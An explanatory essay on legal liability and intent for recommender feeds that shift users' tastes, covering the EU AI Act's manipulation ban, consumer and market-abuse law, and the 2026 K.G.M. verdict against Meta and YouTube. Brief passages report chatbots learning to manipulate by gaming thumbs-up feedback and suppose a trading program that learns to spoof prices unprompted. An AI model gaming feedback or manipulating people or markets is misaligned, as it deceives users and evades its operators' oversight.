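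The common law has a similar rule about dogs. Traditionally, an owner who took reasonable care was not liable for a dog's first bite unless he already had reason to know that the dog was dangerous. After the first bite, he was liable for the next one even if he took reasonable care. Hilbert mentions a cyberbullying case in which parents had a continuing duty to supervise their child once they knew what the child was doing online.

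Leaving the feed running still isn't the same as intending the change. Suppose the engineers offered the managers a new version that got just as many clicks without affecting anyone's taste. Managers who would install it at once see the change as a drawback, though one that falls on other people. But if they would hesitate, perhaps because clothing companies have started buying more advertising, they have begun to want the change. The feed is then turning into a planned campaign, even if every user sees the same videos as before.

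What the managers should do about the report also depends on how strong its evidence is. If it found only that people who watch parcel videos tend to buy more clothes, the managers should order a better study, since people who already like clothes may choose those videos. If it describes an experiment in which the feed clearly changed people's preferences, the managers should decide whether to fix the feed or switch it off.

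If people were blamed only for effects they knew about, a company's safest policy would be never to commission a report on its system's effects. Holding companies responsible for what they *should* have known removes much of the advantage of ignorance.

### The chairman who didn't care

In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe tested how ordinary people describe side effects that someone knows about and ignores. He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story. In the first version, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82% said the chairman had harmed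 the environment intentionally.

The second version had "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% of its readers said that the chairman had helped the environment intentionally. In a second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends his men up a hill without caring what happens to them. The results were similar (77% for harm and 30% for help). Across both experiments, people gave the harmful character an average of 4.8 for blame and the helpful one 1.4 for praise, on a scale from 0 to 6.

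The chairman is very like the managers of the known feed, but the experiment doesn't show that people treat indifference as intent. He is just as indifferent in the second version, where he says he doesn't care at all about *helping* the environment, and most people said he hadn't acted intentionally. Their answers changed with whether the side effect was bad.

Philosophers disagree about why. Some think people say "intentionally" to express blame. Richard Holton suggested that someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, while someone can comply with a norm without trying to. On this view, the chairman's knowledge matters because there was a norm he ought to have respected, which is close to Klenk's idea of a norm of care. In follow-up studies, people were much less willing to say that harming the environment was the chairman's *intention* than that he harmed it *intentionally*.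 They seem to distinguish what he aimed to do from what he was prepared to do.

The result therefore supports only the claim that people heavily blame someone who knowingly ignores a harm, and describe what that person did as deliberate. It doesn't apply to the unnoticed feed, whose owner never heard about the side effect. It is also unclear how people would judge the known feed, since some would see nothing bad in a taste for new clothes.

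### From "in order to" to "the effect of"

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed a ban on some manipulative systems as part of the European Union's AI Act. The version that became law in 2024 differs in several ways, including how it treats intent.

| | 2021 draft | Final Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive |
| Link to people's behaviour | Used "in order to" distort it | Has "the objective, or the effect" of distorting it |
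| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm of any kind |
| Weaknesses a system may not exploit | A group's age or disability | An individual's or group's age, disability, or social or economic situation |

The words "in order to" would have excluded the unnoticed feed, because nobody ran it to distort anything. The European Parliament had already added the reference to effects by June 2023, in amendments that *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes and criticises.

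The final text seems to make intent matter again by requiring that a technique be "purposefully" manipulative, since a company might say that it had no such purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the word covers techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choice or that objectively aim to do so. The Commission recognises that a system can learn to manipulate from its training data, or by gaming the feedback people give it, without anyone intending this. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on thumbs-up ratings learned to manipulate in this way. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and the EU's Court of Justice will ultimately decide what "purposefully" means.

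Even on this reading, the unnoticed feed would probably fall outside the ban. A regulator would have to show that the feed used one of the listed techniques, appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, led them to decisions they would not otherwise have made, and caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble says that harm may build up over time, which makes significant harm easier to show for a user who spent her savings over eleven months than for one who bought a few coats she could afford. The preamble also says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not harmful manipulation in itself, so even the planned campaign might fall outside the ban. Hiding who paid for the videos would probably break other laws, though.

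Another difficulty is that Article 5 covers distorted behaviour, not distorted preferences. Franklin and colleagues objected to this in the 2023 text, arguing that a system could escape the ban by changing what people want long before it affects what they do. For example, a user may have come to prefer buying clothes to mending them but still be saving up for her first coat. They proposed prohibiting systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" people's preferences. This would have covered changes in preference, but it would also have brought back the requirement of purpose, and so exempted a feed that changes preferences without anyone intending it.

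### Misled customers and artificial prices

Laws against misleading consumers have long applied without proof of intent. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her choice, whatever the company intended. EU law lets a court order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof of intent or negligence. One reason is that such an order is meant to protect future customers, not to judge the trader's character. A false label will mislead those customers just as badly if the person who wrote it believed it.

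If the owner of the unnoticed feed promises users videos chosen for their long-term benefit, but the system ranks videos by expected clicks, the promise may be deceptive even though he thinks the two are the same. If he promises nothing, he has misled nobody, and the change in his users' tastes isn't in itself a deception.

Some consumer laws refer to a state of mind. New Mexico's covers misleading statements that a company makes "knowingly", although the state's courts include statements the company would have known were misleading if it had taken reasonable care. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026).

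Financial law is split on the same question. In 1976, the US Supreme Court held that the word "manipulative" in securities law implies deliberate conduct designed to deceive investors, though many lower courts treat serious recklessness as enough for securities fraud. In the United Kingdom, the civil rules on market abuse cover trading that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about an investment's price, supply or demand. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the trader intended this, although a criminal prosecution depends on the defendant's state of mind.

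The delegated campaign has a parallel in finance. Suppose a firm trains a trading program to maximise profit, and the program learns to move the price by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone accepts. Nobody told it to do this, and nobody at the firm has noticed. An American regulator may struggle to find anyone with the necessary intent, but a British one can act because the orders gave misleading signals.

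Honest trading moves prices too, so the British rule allows a defence for people who traded for legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. The regulator doesn't have to prove the trader's reasons, but the trader can still use them as a defence. The same problem would be worse for a similar rule on feeds, because every feed probably changes people's tastes a little, and no accepted practice exists for how it may do so.

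### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap were also defendants but settled before the trial.

Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) contains seven questions, none about intent. The first two ask whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five, on warnings, ask whether Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way, and that users would not realise this. They also ask whether Meta failed to warn users adequately, whether a reasonable company would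 have warned them, and whether the failure was a substantial factor in the harm. The jury answered yes to all seven and gave the same answers about YouTube, by ten votes to two according to Good Morning America.

The jurors didn't have to decide whether Meta was like the managers of the known feed or like a negligent owner of the unnoticed one, because the form's wording, "know or should it reasonably have known", covers both. They did hear evidence about what Meta knew. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial*, an outside study that Instagram commissioned in 2019 reportedly found that teenagers described their use of it in terms suggesting compulsion. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that the opposing lawyer was mischaracterising the company's documents.

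On a separate form about punishment, the jurors had to say whether K.G.M. had proved by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than the one for negligence, that each company acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". They answered yes for both companies.

In everyday English, malice means wanting to hurt someone. California's civil code defines it more broadly, to include despicable conduct that shows a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. The jurors also didn't have to say on the form which of the three they had found, so their answer doesn't mean they thought anyone at Meta or YouTube wanted to harm children. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from K.G.M.'s law firm, the judge later upheld the punitive damages because there was substantial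 evidence of such disregard in how Meta ran Instagram. This standard resembles Baron's view that a reckless influencer can be a manipulator. It is narrower than Klenk's view, because a company can't consciously disregard a danger it has never thought of.

The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reported a further $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against Google, bringing the total to $6 million.

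Both companies asked for a new trial. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on 9 June, writing that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Meta and then YouTube filed notices of appeal in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

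### Cases since March

Other cases are proceeding while the appeals are pending. In August, a federal appeals court rejected an attempt by Meta, Google, TikTok, Snap and others to stop more than 3,000 similar lawsuits. It held that the companies had appealed too early, so it didn't decide whether the law protects them, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). That month, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

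In the largest outcome so far, Meta agreed on 26 August to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. A federal judge approved the settlement within hours, and Texas announced a separate one of more than $1 billion. The states had accused Meta of encouraging excessive use by young people and misleading the public about the risks. For example, they said the head of Instagram had publicly promoted a feature that nudged children to close the app, even though very few teenagers used it (Michigan Public, 2026).

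Meta's settlement with the states, described in JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), generally limits teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and requires Meta to offer them a feed that isn't personalised. An independent auditor will check compliance, and most of the obligations last ten years. Meta doesn't admit wrongdoing, and the states got changes to the product without proving what anyone at Meta had meant or known. Individuals can still sue over the harm they say they suffered.

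Individual cases are still going ahead. In July, a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after the other companies had settled. Jury selection for another trial, against Meta and Snap, began in the autumn (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*).

### Product or editor?

Critics of the Los Angeles verdict argue that it treats editorial choice as a product defect. Section 230, a US law of 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. K.G.M.'s lawyers avoided both obstacles by attacking design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling rather than the videos and posts. The law professor Eric Goldman thinks this distinction between design and content is illusory. He says in *Comments on the Jury Verdict* (2026) that social media services consist of other people's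 content and that how to arrange it is a publisher's decision.

Mike Masnick makes the same point with a thought experiment in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He imagines an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay and notifications, but where every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would get addicted to it, so he concludes that the harm must come from the content.

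The thought experiment shows that the features do no harm without interesting content, but they may still add to the harm when the content is interesting. Similarly, a swimming pool without a fence is badly designed even though nobody can drown in it when it's empty. A better test would keep the posts the same and switch off autoplay. If people then stopped watching when they had meant to, the design was causing some of the harm.

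*Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a harder objection from the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky. He says that all media try to keep people's attention, which is why television episodes and novel chapters end on cliffhangers. If trying to hold someone's attention were enough for liability, novelists would be liable too. The jury's questions partly avoid this result because they require negligence, danger and actual harm, but they leave each jury to decide how much attention-seeking is too much.

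For the unnoticed feed, the critics' objection is strongest where the verdict doesn't apply. The judge told the jurors that they couldn't hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. But a recommender changes tastes mainly through what it recommends. So even if the verdict survives on appeal, a user whose feed had given her a taste for new clothes could not rely on it. She would have to show that autoplay or endless scrolling had harmed her, regardless of which videos they showed.

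American courts disagree about whether recommendations should have this protection. In 2024, as Hilbert recounts, one federal appeals court held that the selection TikTok's algorithm makes is TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 doesn't cover it. If other courts follow, a company could have to answer for its recommendations, but it could also try to defend them as free speech.

Intent matters to that defence too. Also in 2024, the US Supreme Court said that a platform is expressing itself when it applies its own standards to what appears in its feeds. It left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. If a company says nobody chose what its feed does to people, it can more easily answer a charge of manipulation, but it has a weaker claim to be acting as an editor.
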